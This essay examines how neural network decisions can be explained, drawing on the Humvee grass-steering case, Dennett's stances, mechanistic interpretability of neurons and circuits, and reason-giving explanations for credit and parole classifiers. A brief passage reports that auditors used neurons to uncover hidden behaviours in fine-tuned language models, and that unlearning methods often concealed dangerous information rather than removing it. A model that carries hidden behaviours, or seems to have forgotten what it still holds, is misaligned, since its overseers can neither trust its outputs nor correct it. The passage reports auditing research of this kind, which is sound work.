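One such solution nearly caused a crash in 1991, as Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* recounts. Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, was teaching a neural network to drive a military Humvee. He would drive for a few minutes while the computer recorded the camera view and his responses, and then let the network steer. This went well until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved to one side, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel.

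He could not look up the cause in the network's weights, because what it had learned was spread across many of them. After extensively testing its responses to a wide range of images, he discovered that the network had been using the grass at the side of the road to judge the road's direction, so the appearance of the bridge disrupted its steering. In such tests, if the steering changes when only the grass changes, but not when only the road surface changes, the network is steering by the grass.

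This finding explains both the swerve and why the network had driven well before it. On roads with grassy edges, the grass runs in the same direction as the road, so a network that follows the grass makes few errors. Nothing in the training objective favoured the road over the grass. The finding also predicts failures nobody has seen yet, such as in a car park or on a road with snow on both sides.

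An engineering explanation can also suggest repairs. An engineer could add drives over bridges and through city centres to the training data, where steering by grass would cause errors that training would then reduce. Or she could crop the roadside out of the pictures. She would have to repeat the tests after either change, since the network might switch to another shortcut, such as steering by a crash barrier. Such repairs can help without fully solving the problem. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed header words from their training posts, the retrained classifier did better on ordinary web pages but still got nearly a third of them wrong.

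### Parts that nobody designed

From Dennett's design stance, we assume that each part of a system suits its function and works, so when a prediction fails, we look for a broken part. No part of Pomerleau's network had broken, so its failure is awkward to describe from this stance.

Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) argue in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* that Dennett treated two different stances as one. He argued that a designer's intentions don't settle what a thing is for, since we can use an old iron as a doorstop or a large computer as an anchor. But he also described reverse engineering as reconstructing the original engineers' reasons. Vermaas and colleagues therefore replace his design stance with two. In the *teleological design stance*, the person giving the explanation assigns functions to the parts to suit her own purposes. In the *intentional designer stance*, she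 assumes that another rational agent assigned them. Engineers need both stances. They say that an electric buzzer is for making a sound because its designer meant it to make one. But if a spark from a switch sets off a gas explosion, investigators can say that the switch functioned as a detonator without supposing that anyone designed it as one.

Philosophers have criticised Dennett's original design stance on several grounds. Lynne Rudder Baker argued that an artefact malfunctions only by the standard of what its designers or users intended. If the same is true of organisms, to which Dennett also applied the design stance, then that stance already depends on the intentional stance. If malfunction instead doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, the design stance tends to reduce to the physical stance. Matthew Ratcliffe, following Jerry Fodor, argued that design requires a designer, so taking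 the design stance means treating someone as having beliefs and aims.

Krist Vaesen and Melissa van Amerongen objected that people do rely on makers' intentions to judge what an object is for, and sometimes should. Some Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and would work as batteries, so someone who considered only what the vessels are well suited to do would conclude that they produced electricity. A rival theory is that the vessels held sacred scrolls, and that their makers believed these metals protected against divine terror. An archaeologist can defend that theory only by considering what the Babylonians believed.

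Which of the two stances we take rarely matters for a radio, because a designer chose each part for the job it does, but it matters a great deal for a trained network. Pomerleau gave the whole network the function of steering, but nobody gave any hidden unit the function of detecting grass. A procedure that reduced errors set the unit's weights. An engineer who calls it a grass detector is like the investigators who call the switch a detonator. Her description may be true and useful, but it doesn't imply that anyone wanted the network to look for grass. She also can't say that the unit malfunctioned at the bridge, because nobody had assigned it a function. Only the network as a whole failed to do what Pomerleau wanted.

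Someone could reply that training is a kind of designer, as natural selection is. Ruth Garrett Millikan, another of Dennett's critics, allows for both kinds of design and thinks that design is what entitles us to expect behaviour to continue. If an organism behaved rationally by accident, we would be foolish to expect it to go on doing so. Training strengthened the grass detector because it reduced errors, so the detector is not an accident. By Millikan's reasoning, we can expect it to keep the Humvee on roads like those in the training data, but we have no such grounds for trusting it on a bridge.

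This reply works only if we can say which part training selected. A training step adjusts all the weights at once, without treating any group of them as a whole. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, started from the Darwinian idea that training selects *circuits*, groups of connected units that carry out some task together, but came to think that the real confusion is over what counts as a circuit. Until someone settles that, it is unclear what the grass detector includes, and therefore what training gave a function to.

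### A complete record of training

Pomerleau could in principle have saved every weight at every step and replayed the whole training run. Stein and Raidl argue that engineers with this perfect record of how the weights changed would still face *learning opacity*, meaning they would not understand why training went as it did.

One cause is feedback between the weights. In its simplest form, a training step changes each weight by this rule:

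wᵢ(new) = wᵢ(old) − ε · ∂L/∂wᵢ

Here L is the error on the current training case, ∂L/∂wᵢ is the rate at which that error changes with weight i, and ε is a small number called the learning rate. Because ∂L/∂wᵢ can depend on every weight in the network, the change in each weight can depend on all the others, which are also changing.

We can see the effect in an invented network with only two weights. It multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂, and its one training case has an input of 1 and a correct output of 1. The squared error is (1 − w₁w₂)². If w₁ starts at 0.1 and w₂ at 1, then w₁ at first changes ten times as fast as w₂, and if the steps are small, the weights end up near 0.79 and 1.27. If we swap the starting values, the final values swap too. If both weights start at 0, both rates are 0 and the network never learns. The two successful runs produce networks that behave identically,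 so an explanation of why w₁ is 0.79 in one and 1.27 in the other has to include where both weights started, as well as the task.

Algebra is enough to predict how two weights will develop. Stein and Raidl say that researchers struggle to find any useful theory of how individual weights develop in networks of realistic size, so they run experiments and generalise from the results. The most important initial choice is usually the probability distribution from which they draw the first weights. In one experiment, changing a single parameter of that distribution determined whether a network learned its task. In another, a similar change altered test error by up to 12%. For comparison, the winning error rate in the best-known image-recognition contest fell from 16% to 2.3% between 2012 and 2017.

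Training is also sensitive to the data, including their order. Networks trained to classify simple shapes before more varied ones differed in accuracy from networks trained only on the varied ones. Stein and Raidl also cite an experiment in which researchers changed one training image too slightly for anyone to notice, and the resulting network reversed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

A meteorologist has trouble predicting the weather partly because she can't measure the atmosphere exactly. Engineers do have the exact rule, data and starting weights, but according to Stein and Raidl they lack *pragmatic understanding*, the ability to anticipate roughly what a choice will lead to without running the whole process. This limits what anyone can say about how a particular unit came to have its weights. It matters much less for an explanation like Pomerleau's, which depends only on the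 fact that grass and road ran in the same direction in the training pictures.

### How ten units detect a curve

Engineers can find out what a part of a network does even if they don't know how it arose. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a network by identifying its internal features and how they interact. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza connects this research to a view from the philosophy of science, that we explain something by showing how a mechanism produces it. Researchers break the mechanism down into parts and tasks (*decomposition*) and work out which part performs which task (*localisation*). They may then build a working model from these findings (*recomposition*).

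Rabiza's main example of such an explanation is a 2021 study by Nick Cammarata and others at OpenAI. They investigated InceptionV1, a version of Google's Inception network that classifies photographs.

The researchers first found a family of ten units in the network's fifth layer that responded to curves. They studied units partly through *feature visualisation*, in which a program produces images that show what a unit responds to.

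Next they traced how the curve detectors worked. For each unit, they displayed the weights on its connections from the previous layer, labelled the units those connections came from, and grouped those units into families. They repeated this layer by layer back to the pixels. They found that units in the earliest layers respond to simple stripes at a particular angle. These feed units that respond to rough beginnings of lines, which feed units for lines and early curves. The curve detectors combine the outputs of those units.

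If this account was right, the researchers should have been able to make curve detectors without training. They took a blank network and set its weights by hand to reproduce the families of units and the connections they had described. Then they presented the same artificial images to this network and the trained one. The handmade detectors responded very much as the trained ones did.

The last step makes this a much stronger explanation than a label on a unit would be, because an account that had left out something important would probably have produced detectors that didn't work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as requiring explanations that are causal and that, like this one, can be falsified. They also argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. The curve study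 fits that idea, but it covers ten units in the fifth layer of a network with 22 layers and more than five million parameters. It doesn't explain why InceptionV1 would call a particular photograph a husky.

Some philosophers doubt that this approach can go much further. Rabiza discusses the objection that a complete mechanistic explanation has to include the physical parts, whereas a network is a mathematical structure that many different computers could run. Rabiza answers that the explanation can be a sketch that deliberately omits the hardware, which seldom makes a decision right or wrong. Daniel Kostić objects that large networks are too complex to explain mechanistically in practice. Rabiza takes this objection more seriously, and concedes that small local mechanisms may be the best we can hope for, as in neuroscience. Understanding each part also doesn't guarantee understanding the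 rule that the whole network follows.

### Can people understand single neurons?

Unlike the curve detectors, many units in InceptionV1 seemed to respond to unrelated things. In 2023, Anthropic gave the example of one that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a unit, or neuron, *polysemantic*. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Anthropic therefore trained a second network to describe the activity of 512 neurons in a small language model as combinations of more than 4,000 learned features. Rabiza reports that many of these features had a clear subject, such as DNA sequences or Hebrew text, and that a human evaluator found them much easier to interpret than the neurons.

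In 2026 several researchers argued that a language model's original neurons were good enough for describing its computations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe these computations as sparsely as learned features do, so circuits made of neurons need not have more components.

In October 2026, Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed a broader claim as a working hypothesis. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that roughly 90% of them in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most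 generous measure.

Cammarata thinks that a neuron's job spreads to neighbouring cases as training continues, and that researchers mistook the result for a set of unrelated jobs. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated jobs. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been interpretable, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. Cammarata warns that such percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and on how many weak activations one includes.

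The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of neurons in a different model. AI agents wrote a short description of what each neuron does. Given the description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then put back the activations that the judge had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The second result is more impressive because telling a relevant passage from random text may be easy, while the guessed activations can only repair the damage if the description captures something that the rest of the network uses.

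Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In one language model, for instance, a neuron adds the same name, "John", for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

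*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025), however, finds that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, explanations in terms of single neurons are less complete and harder to understand than explanations in terms of patterns across many neurons. This may not contradict Cammarata, who blames the untidiness of early image networks on their architecture. Even so, a hospital with an older classifier shouldn't assume that anyone can interpret its neurons.

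### Would understandable parts supply a decisive reason?

Even a perfect label for every neuron might not give an engineer a decisive reason. The invented credit model has 201 parts with plain meanings, and none of them was decisive for A. The parts of a large network could turn out to be just as easy to understand, with none of them decisive.

The new findings suggest that this is common in language models. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, reports how many neurons a model must keep active for each token (a word or piece of a word) to limit the rise in its average error to 2.9%. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but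 the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has far more neurons.

That measures how well a model predicts text in general, so it isn't a count of the reasons for one decision. A simple yes-or-no output might depend on far fewer neurons. Hornischer and Leitgeb, for example, reversed nearly all of a small model's correct verdicts on film reviews by changing ten numbers in its last layer. But they changed all ten at once, so their result doesn't show that any one of them was decisive.

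But understandable parts can sometimes reveal a decisive reason that a list of inputs would hide. Suppose the bank's new network has a hidden unit that adds 3.0 to the score whenever an applicant's file contains at least 20 of 30 entries that are typical of a recent job loss. A's file has all 30, and everything else in it cancels out, so her score is 3.0. Deleting any one of the 30 entries, or even any ten, leaves her score unchanged, so no single entry was decisive. But if an engineer switches off the unit, the score falls to 0 and the bank accepts her. The engineer can then tell A that the network refused her because her file as a whole looks like that of someone who has just lost a job.

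Whether a network groups weak signals like this has to be checked for each network and each output. If the network doesn't group them, better interpretability will give A a clearer version of the long list she could already have got from the credit model.

### What remains once the engineer has finished

Engineers can predict and repair failures without finding a decisive reason, and knowledge of the internal parts helps them check a repair. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in language models that had received further training. The same research tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous information, and most of them appeared to hide the information rather than remove it. An engineer who checked only the model's answers could have wrongly concluded that the information was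 gone.

These uses have begun to shape the research. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully understanding networks by decomposing them, but has shifted over the past year towards work that can help with safety sooner. That work includes investigating why a model misbehaved, which often requires finding out what in its situation drove the decision, much the same kind of explanation as A wants from the bank.

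An engineering explanation also helps assign responsibility. SmartCredit's builders chose its labels, data and training objective, and the bank chose the cut-off. Learning opacity only partly excuses them. Pomerleau could hardly have foreseen a grass detector, but anyone who trains a network knows that it may pick up a shortcut and can test for one before relying on it. Similarly, nobody designed the switch in the gas explosion as a detonator, but whoever installed an ordinary switch beside a gas tank might still be to blame.

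An engineer can't fully judge from this stance whether the considerations were good ones. She can show that grass is a poor guide on bridges and that a score of 3.0 overstates the risk of default, both of which are failures by the builders' own standard. But even if French film did predict default, Lucie would still have a grievance about being rated by it, and no test of accuracy would resolve that grievance.

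Even when the only aim is an accurate prediction, knowing how accurate a classifier is may not be enough to act on. In Scientific American, the computer scientist Andrea Vedaldi imagines a network that has learned from old mammograms to recognise signs of future breast cancer that no doctor knows about. A healthy woman can use the network's error rate to judge how far to trust its warning, but she has to decide about preventive surgery without knowing what the risk factor is. Mechanistic research might identify the sign, and her doctors could then study it for themselves. That would give them a reason to worry, but it would not show that the network had regarded the sign as a reason.

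An engineer may reply that once she has described the objective, the data, the errors and the parts, there is nothing more to explain. On this view, asking how A's late payments looked to the network wrongly assumes that the network has a point of view. She may add that the bank has to decide whether late payments are a fair ground for refusing someone, because the answer is not a hidden fact about the network.

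The point about fairness is right, since the bank has to defend its own policy however its software works. The point about the river needs more support, because a complete account of causes doesn't rule out reasons. Zednik gives the example of a ball on a pool table. We can say that it moved because another ball hit it, derive its motion mathematically from the other ball's motion, or say that it went into the pocket because Johnny wanted to win and believed that sinking it was the way to do so. A more detailed physical explanation wouldn't rule out Johnny's reason, and neither would a full description of his brain.

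The two kinds of explanation can therefore coexist, and which one we need may vary with the case. Halina (2023), in *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI*, considers the proposal that we should ask for explanations in terms of beliefs and aims when AI replaces a human decision-maker. Halina argues that knowing a system's inner workings is often more useful in science, but thinks that neither kind of explanation suits every case. If a classifier has no reasons of its own, it must lack something that Johnny has. An engineer who wants to show this has to say what that something is before she can look for it in the weights.

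## Is it enough that beliefs and goals predict what the system does?

Johnny wanted to win and believed that sinking the ball was the way to do it. Dennett's intentional stance makes it harder to use such beliefs and goals to distinguish him from a classifier. In later work, Dennett counts anything as an intentional system if it is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from that stance. SmartCredit qualifies too if people can predict its scores more easily by treating it as an assessor with opinions about borrowers. Zerilli builds on this idea to argue that explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are often all anyone needs to judge an automated decision.

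### From human deciders to machines

Critics of post hoc explanations object that they are easy to understand only because they give up completeness, and sometimes faithfulness. Zerilli accepts the description but denies that it is always a fault. He is concerned with explanations that help people assess whether a decision was justified, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a machine takes over a decision from a person, we should hold it to the same standards as the person, unless something about the machine gives us a reason not to.
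2. We normally assess a person's decision from an explanation in terms of her beliefs and aims.
3. Such explanations serve this purpose because they are brief and they let us predict what the decider will do.
4. We can explain many machines' decisions in the same way, just as briefly and with enough predictive success.
5. So these explanations are often enough for assessing machines' decisions.

Zerilli gives two grounds for the first step. The first is that the machine holds an office a person used to hold and affects the same rights and interests. The second is that the human brain is as hard to follow as a deep network. Both are Type 2 systems in Marr's terms, yet nobody asks a judge for a complete account of her neurons. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues instead that human and AI decision-making are not equally opaque.

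To show why brevity matters, Zerilli imagines a council that bans tall buildings. A resident could demand brain scans of every councillor at crucial moments before the vote. She would learn far more from the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, such as a belief that the ban would protect the area's parks.

Prediction matters because it tests the explanation. If the council really acted to protect the parks, we should be able to predict that it would vote the same way in a replay of events. But prediction isn't sufficient, since a second copy of SmartCredit would predict all of its scores without explaining any of them.

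Zerilli requires explanations of a network to predict its outputs significantly better than chance, and at least as well as people's stated reasons predict what people do. He admits that it may be impossible to measure how well stated reasons reflect what led someone to act, and psychologists have evidence that people often misreport their reasons. His standard therefore compares explanations with an unknown quantity. He thinks supervised classifiers will meet it anyway, because they are too unsophisticated to deceive anyone and unlikely to be more complex than brains.

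### A network for parole decisions

Zerilli's main example is a neural network from a 2017 dissertation by Turgut Ozkan, which classifies offenders by whether they are likely to reoffend. It takes 80 inputs and passes them through three hidden layers of 10, 40 and 4 units. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has fewer than 1,400 connections, compared with about 150,000 in SmartCredit.

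Zerilli imagines a network like this scoring prisoners who are up for parole. He treats its inputs as beliefs about the prisoner, much as a chess program has beliefs about where the pieces are. The network also has general beliefs, which it acquired in training and which its weights encode. He gives three examples, which he describes as very crude:

- If the offence is more serious than m and the prisoner is older than b, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
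- If the prisoner has more than n recorded episodes, the risk is high. Otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner has behaved well, the risk is low. Otherwise it is high.

Suppose seriousness runs from 1 to 10, m is 8 and b is 21. If these are all the network's general beliefs, anyone can predict that it will give a low risk score to a well-behaved 18-year-old who has committed a first offence of category 7.

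The prediction is easy because all three rules give the same answer. Each rule divides prisoners into two groups, which makes eight combinations, and the rules agree about only two of them. For example, a well-behaved 40-year-old whose first offence is of category 9 is a high risk under the rule about seriousness and age but a low risk under the other two. To predict his score, we also need to know how much each belief counts, so we have to look for weights again. Zerilli notes that beliefs of this kind may hold only for particular decisions and may contradict the network's more general beliefs. If so, an explanation that is right about one prisoner may give the wrong prediction for another.

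The network's goal is to give prisoners risk scores. Zerilli concedes that this goal is close to trivial, because it amounts to doing what the network does, but he thinks that attributing it still helps with prediction. A member of a parole board might believe that a prisoner is dangerous and release him anyway because of a secret connection between them, so we need to know her aims as well as her beliefs to predict her decision. A classifier has no ulterior motives, so we can safely assume that its score will follow from its beliefs.

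Sometimes knowing one of a system's beliefs is enough to reject its decision. If a tool rated you a high risk because it associated crime with Hispanic heritage and with having a sibling convicted for union picketing, you could challenge the rating without knowing much more about the tool. Similarly, we can dismiss the husky classifier's verdicts once we know it treats snow as the sign of a wolf.

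Zerilli's evidence that a few beliefs can predict what a complicated tool does is weaker. He says Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS's ratings could be predicted from a defendant's age and previous convictions, but their formula predicted whether defendants would reoffend, not how COMPAS would rate them.

### Where beliefs and goals are not enough

Zerilli allows several exceptions. One is when an explanation fails to predict reliably. Another is when engineers have to repair a malfunction and need to know about the system's design. He also suggests that we should expect a deeper explanation the simpler a system is and the less its workings resemble a decision, unless so little is at stake that we would be happy to toss a coin.

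Another exception arises when we know what a system believes but not how to interpret that belief. For example, a system might find that pneumonia patients with asthma are more likely to recover. This is probably because hospitals treat these patients more aggressively, so a doctor who treated them less because of the finding would remove the cause of their recovery. Other strange correlations have no known explanation, so even a detailed account of the system may not be enough to judge whether its decision was justified.

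Zerilli also concedes that current methods will probably fall short when many features contribute equally to an output. A partial list of features may not predict what the system does, and a full list may be too long to understand. This is applicant A's situation, and the invented credit model shows how serious the problem can be. Suppose the model's assumptions about applicants who have never been bankrupt are correct. Someone who knows only eleven of the 200 signals could predict a refusal for such an applicant whenever most of those eleven count against them. She would match the model's decision about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. To match it 90% of the time, she would need to know about 170 signals.

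Yet one short belief predicts every verdict on these applicants: if more signals count against an applicant than for her, she will probably default. Anyone with the two totals can apply it, but A can't use it to judge whether the bank treated her fairly, because it leaves out what the signals are. Her neighbourhood might be one of them, or her taste in films. An explanation can therefore be brief and predict perfectly, as Zerilli asks, and still be useless for assessing a decision. It also has to include the considerations that someone might object to, and there are 115 of those in A's case.

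### What a human overseer needs

Zerilli mainly considers the person affected by a decision. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, consider the person who has to answer for it. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects an applicant, April, because she is a Black woman, and we can rightly blame him. If his company's software ranks her last for the same reason and excludes her automatically, there may be nobody to blame. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. The people who built or bought the software might be indirectly responsible, but perhaps not if none of them could have foreseen the discrimination.

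Baum and colleagues argue that closing the gap often requires a human to make the decision while the software only makes recommendations. But Herbert can't be fully responsible if he doesn't know enough about what he is doing. If he follows the ranking without knowing what it is based on, he may be responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her. He therefore needs an explanation of the recommendation, and Baum and colleagues think an explanation in terms of reasons is especially suitable when he disagrees with the software.

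Suppose Herbert would have ranked April first. The software may have information he lacks, and he may know something that isn't in its data. The best decision might depend on combining the two, which he can't do unless he knows what the software relied on.

This is a good argument that Herbert needs to know which considerations counted and roughly how much, but it doesn't show that the software treated them as points against April. If he learns that a gap in her employment lowered her ranking, and knows she was ill at the time, he can correct for it whether or not the software has attitudes. There also may not be a manageable explanation, even if he needs one. If 115 weak signals put April last, he will have trouble comparing them with his own three or four reasons for hiring her.

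In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues make the bolder claim that it can be appropriate to explain an AI system's outputs by its own practical reasons and reasoning. They start from the premise that we use these systems because they work so well for us. Schmidt's remarks in an interview, *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (Schmidt and Steffen 2025), suggest how the premise might support the claim. She says that an autonomous system is trustworthy for a user only if it shares the user's goal and pursues it competently, using the information relevant in the context. A route planner that gets people home quickly and changes its route when a road closes seems to fit this description, and the closure looks like its reason for the change.

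Working well isn't enough, however. A good barometer also works well for us, and its reading changes with the air pressure. We could exclude the barometer by requiring a system to weigh many considerations against one another, but then the credit model would qualify, even though it only adds up numbers.

### Would they be the system's own reasons?

Graff thinks Zerilli, and Baum and colleagues, are wrong to treat explanations of black-box models as reason explanations. Graff's two objections came up earlier in the discussion of the barometer, and each is worth testing on an actual decision.

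A loan officer who refuses A because of her late payments treats them as counting against the loan. Graff first objects that it is unclear how an opaque model's states could ground such a *normative attitude*.

How damaging this is depends on what it takes to treat something as counting against a loan. A modest answer is that the officer treats a late payment this way if she would be more willing to lend without it, lets other evidence outweigh it, and would stop counting it if she learned that the bank had recorded it by mistake. The credit model meets the first two conditions. It can't meet the third because it has no input for recording errors, so it would still add 0.1. A deep network trained on files that include corrections might learn to meet all three. If the modest answer is right, engineers can test whether a network meets these conditions, and some may pass. A sceptic who thinks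 more is required has to say what else the officer's brain does when she treats the late payments as a reason.

The modest answer may still be too generous, as the clerk who has memorised the credit model's weights shows. He has plenty of attitudes, and he might also skip entries he knew to be mistaken, because the bank's instructions told him to. But he may have no opinion about whether late payments matter. He refuses A because her total is above 0. So a consideration such as late payments can affect what a person does without being one of his reasons for doing it.

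Graff's second objection concerns interpretative accounts. On these accounts, a reason explanation shows the decision in a favourable light from the decider's point of view and has to stand up to further normative why-questions. Logins, in *Normative Reasons*, gives "Why should I do this?" as an example of such a question and argues that normative reasons are appropriate answers to it. The loan officer can easily answer that late payments matter because people who have missed payments often miss more, and that this matters because the bank wants its money back. Her answers make sense to us because we recognise her beliefs and concerns.

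The husky classifier does better here than one might expect. When someone asks why the snow matters, we can point to the classifier's 20 training pictures, from which a person might have drawn the same conclusion. But if they then ask why it matters whether the animal is a wolf, we can only say what the researchers wanted. And if a classifier relies on a texture that people can't see, we can't even explain why the texture matters in a way that we could recognise as favourable. Zerilli's own account of goals supports Graff here, because "to do what it does" is not a recognisable concern.

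In the doctoral dissertation *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), Graff gives a Wittgensteinian account on which AI systems don't have moral reasons because they don't share our *form of life*, roughly the common practices within which our reasons make sense. This is a larger difference than missing goals. The dissertation also develops a logic that gives moral reasons numerical values and combines them, and it uses the logic's similarity to neural networks to sketch how backpropagation could learn the values. Graff thinks that a system may be able to respond to moral considerations in this way within a limited domain, even if it has no moral reasons.

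Zerilli's best answer is to stop insisting on the word "reason". He uses "belief" and "desire" only by analogy, for whatever plays the role in interpreting a machine that beliefs and desires play in interpreting a person. He also says that an explanation without these words would do just as well if it were as brief and predictive. A prisoner can object to being rated on her sibling's conviction whether she is told that the network "believes" such convictions are a bad sign or that they raise the scores it gives. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, likewise argues that explanation methods can provide public justificatory reasons for an opaque system's outputs. People can examine such a reason without settling whether the machine acted on it.

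But this answer weakens the comparison with human deciders. We accept short explanations from people partly because we can ask them further questions and expect sensible answers. If a classifier's explanation doesn't support such questions, the comparison doesn't show that the explanation is good enough, and Zerilli has to rely on brevity and prediction alone. He must also still answer Graff's worry about false expectations. A farmer who hears that a camera "believes" there is a wolf in the field may expect it to know much more about wolves than that they appear in snow.

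### What would make the description true?

Zerilli can leave open whether SmartCredit really believes anything about Lucie, but Lucie may want to know. Cappelen and Dever approach the matter through meaning. After the bank tells her that 550 is a credit score, Lucie asks what *makes* the number an assessment of her creditworthiness, and how it results from other meaningful considerations that SmartCredit took into account. The bank can answer the first question by describing the system's training. With different training data, the same program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation or favourite films.

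Cappelen and Dever defend *externalism* about AI systems, the view that what a system's states are about depends partly on facts outside it. They start from Saul Kripke's theory of names, on which a name refers to a particular person because someone once gave it to her and others passed it on, even if its current users have mostly false beliefs about her. Cappelen and Dever think existing externalist theories are too closely tailored to humans, so they adapt them to machines. On their account, SmartCredit's output can mean "high risk" because of the system's causal history.

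If they are right, successful prediction can't settle what a network believes. Engineers could train one network on records of who defaulted and another on records of who cancelled a gym membership and, by an extraordinary coincidence, end up with identical weights. The two networks would give the same number for every file, so anything that predicted the outputs of one would predict those of the other. But a high number from the first would be about default, while a high number from the second would be about gym cancellations. To find this out, an engineer would have to look at how each network was trained.

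But externalism doesn't show that either network has beliefs. A barometer has no beliefs, yet its reading is about air pressure because of how people made and calibrated it. Cappelen and Dever leave aside whether machines could be conscious or have minds like ours. They ask separately what makes an output a commitment, as an assertion is, and connect the answer to the output's function.

Even in a system with the right history, a belief has to affect how the system works internally. In 2025, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers look for *propositional attitudes*, such as beliefs and desires, inside AI systems, a project he calls propositional interpretability. This is more demanding than labelling a unit "job loss". A researcher would have to show that the network represents this applicant as having lost her job, and that it believes this rather than merely entertaining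 the possibility. We can tell the difference in a person because a belief affects many things she says and does. A classifier that produces only one score gives researchers much less evidence.

There is some evidence of belief-like states in larger systems. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time that stayed stable when the prompts changed. He also cites Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that a system trained only to predict words might still form beliefs, because an accurate map of the world is useful for many tasks. They consider whether it does so largely an empirical question. Their argument is weaker for a parole network with 54 hidden units and one task, which may do well without such a map.

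List also argues that a description's usefulness can be evidence that it is true. For Dennett, being predictable from the intentional stance is what makes something an intentional system. List thinks the success of intentional explanations is evidence that a system really is an agent, especially if we can't explain its behaviour without them, and that we have similar grounds for believing in gravity. He compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that its holder can drive but isn't what her ability consists in.

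List argues that a low-level description doesn't make a higher-level one false. This is his reply to the objection that a network is only arithmetic, so we can always do without beliefs in principle. Suppose someone on a committee raises his arm because he intends to vote yes. He wouldn't have raised it without the intention, and he still would have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The intention is therefore a *difference-making cause* of the action. The exact state of his neurons is not one, because many slightly different states would also have raised his arm.

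In the invented network with a unit for recent job losses, switching off the unit got A the loan, while deleting any one of the entries it responds to made no difference. By this test, the unit's state is a difference-making cause of the refusal, but no single entry is. If the unit's history also makes its state about job losses, it is fairly natural to say that the network refused A because it represented her as having lost her job. The original credit model has no such unit. Its total passes the test and could count as a belief that A will probably default, but the model did not reach that conclusion from any intermediate beliefs.

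Passing the test doesn't by itself make the network an agent. List uses the test to judge whether a system controls its actions, which is one of his three conditions for free will. Agency is a separate condition, and it requires the system to act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. The third is having alternatives to choose from, which List thinks any intentional explanation already assumes. Schmidt is more doubtful about choice. In the interview, she follows Helen Steward, who holds that human action involves a power to do something or not to do it. A glass just breaks when something hits it hard enough. Schmidt finds it plausible that current AI systems lack the human kind of power.

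List's appeal to indispensability is also awkward to apply to opaque classifiers. We don't need beliefs to explain the credit model, because we can explain it completely as addition. We may need them to explain SmartCredit, but perhaps only because nobody can follow its calculations. If engineers learned to follow them, the need might disappear without any change to the network's weights. List can reply that this would remove some evidence of agency without affecting the agency itself. But evidence that depends on our ignorance is weak. If engineers' failure to follow a network's calculations doesn't show that it has no reasons, it doesn't show that it has beliefs either.

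### Cases that nobody has tried

Suppose a set of beliefs and goals has correctly predicted a classifier's output in 300 randomly chosen cases. If its predictions were wrong in 1% of cases or more, the chance of 300 correct predictions in a row would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 300 successes are therefore good evidence that the predictions will rarely fail on further cases from the same source, but not evidence about cases of a different kind.

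A description of a system's beliefs and goals can fit its past behaviour and still fail in a new situation. Before Pomerleau's Humvee reached the bridge, its steering could have been predicted by saying that it wanted to stay on the road and could see where the road was, or that it wanted to keep the grass at the sides. Both descriptions fitted the drives so far, but only the second would have predicted the swerve. Schmidt similarly argues that we can never be sure an AI system trained to follow ethical norms will follow them in an unforeseen situation.

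People are unpredictable in new situations too. Peters points out that induction always carries a risk of error, even in science done entirely by humans. An explanation can be useful without being certain, but it should at least be right about the cases that matter to the person asking.

One of Zerilli's own examples shows why accurate prediction is not always enough. He imagines a network that has no input for race but predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race in the data. He says an explanation that cited race as the reason for a high score would be somewhat misleading, but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately, since it would reflect a real pattern partly due to discrimination.

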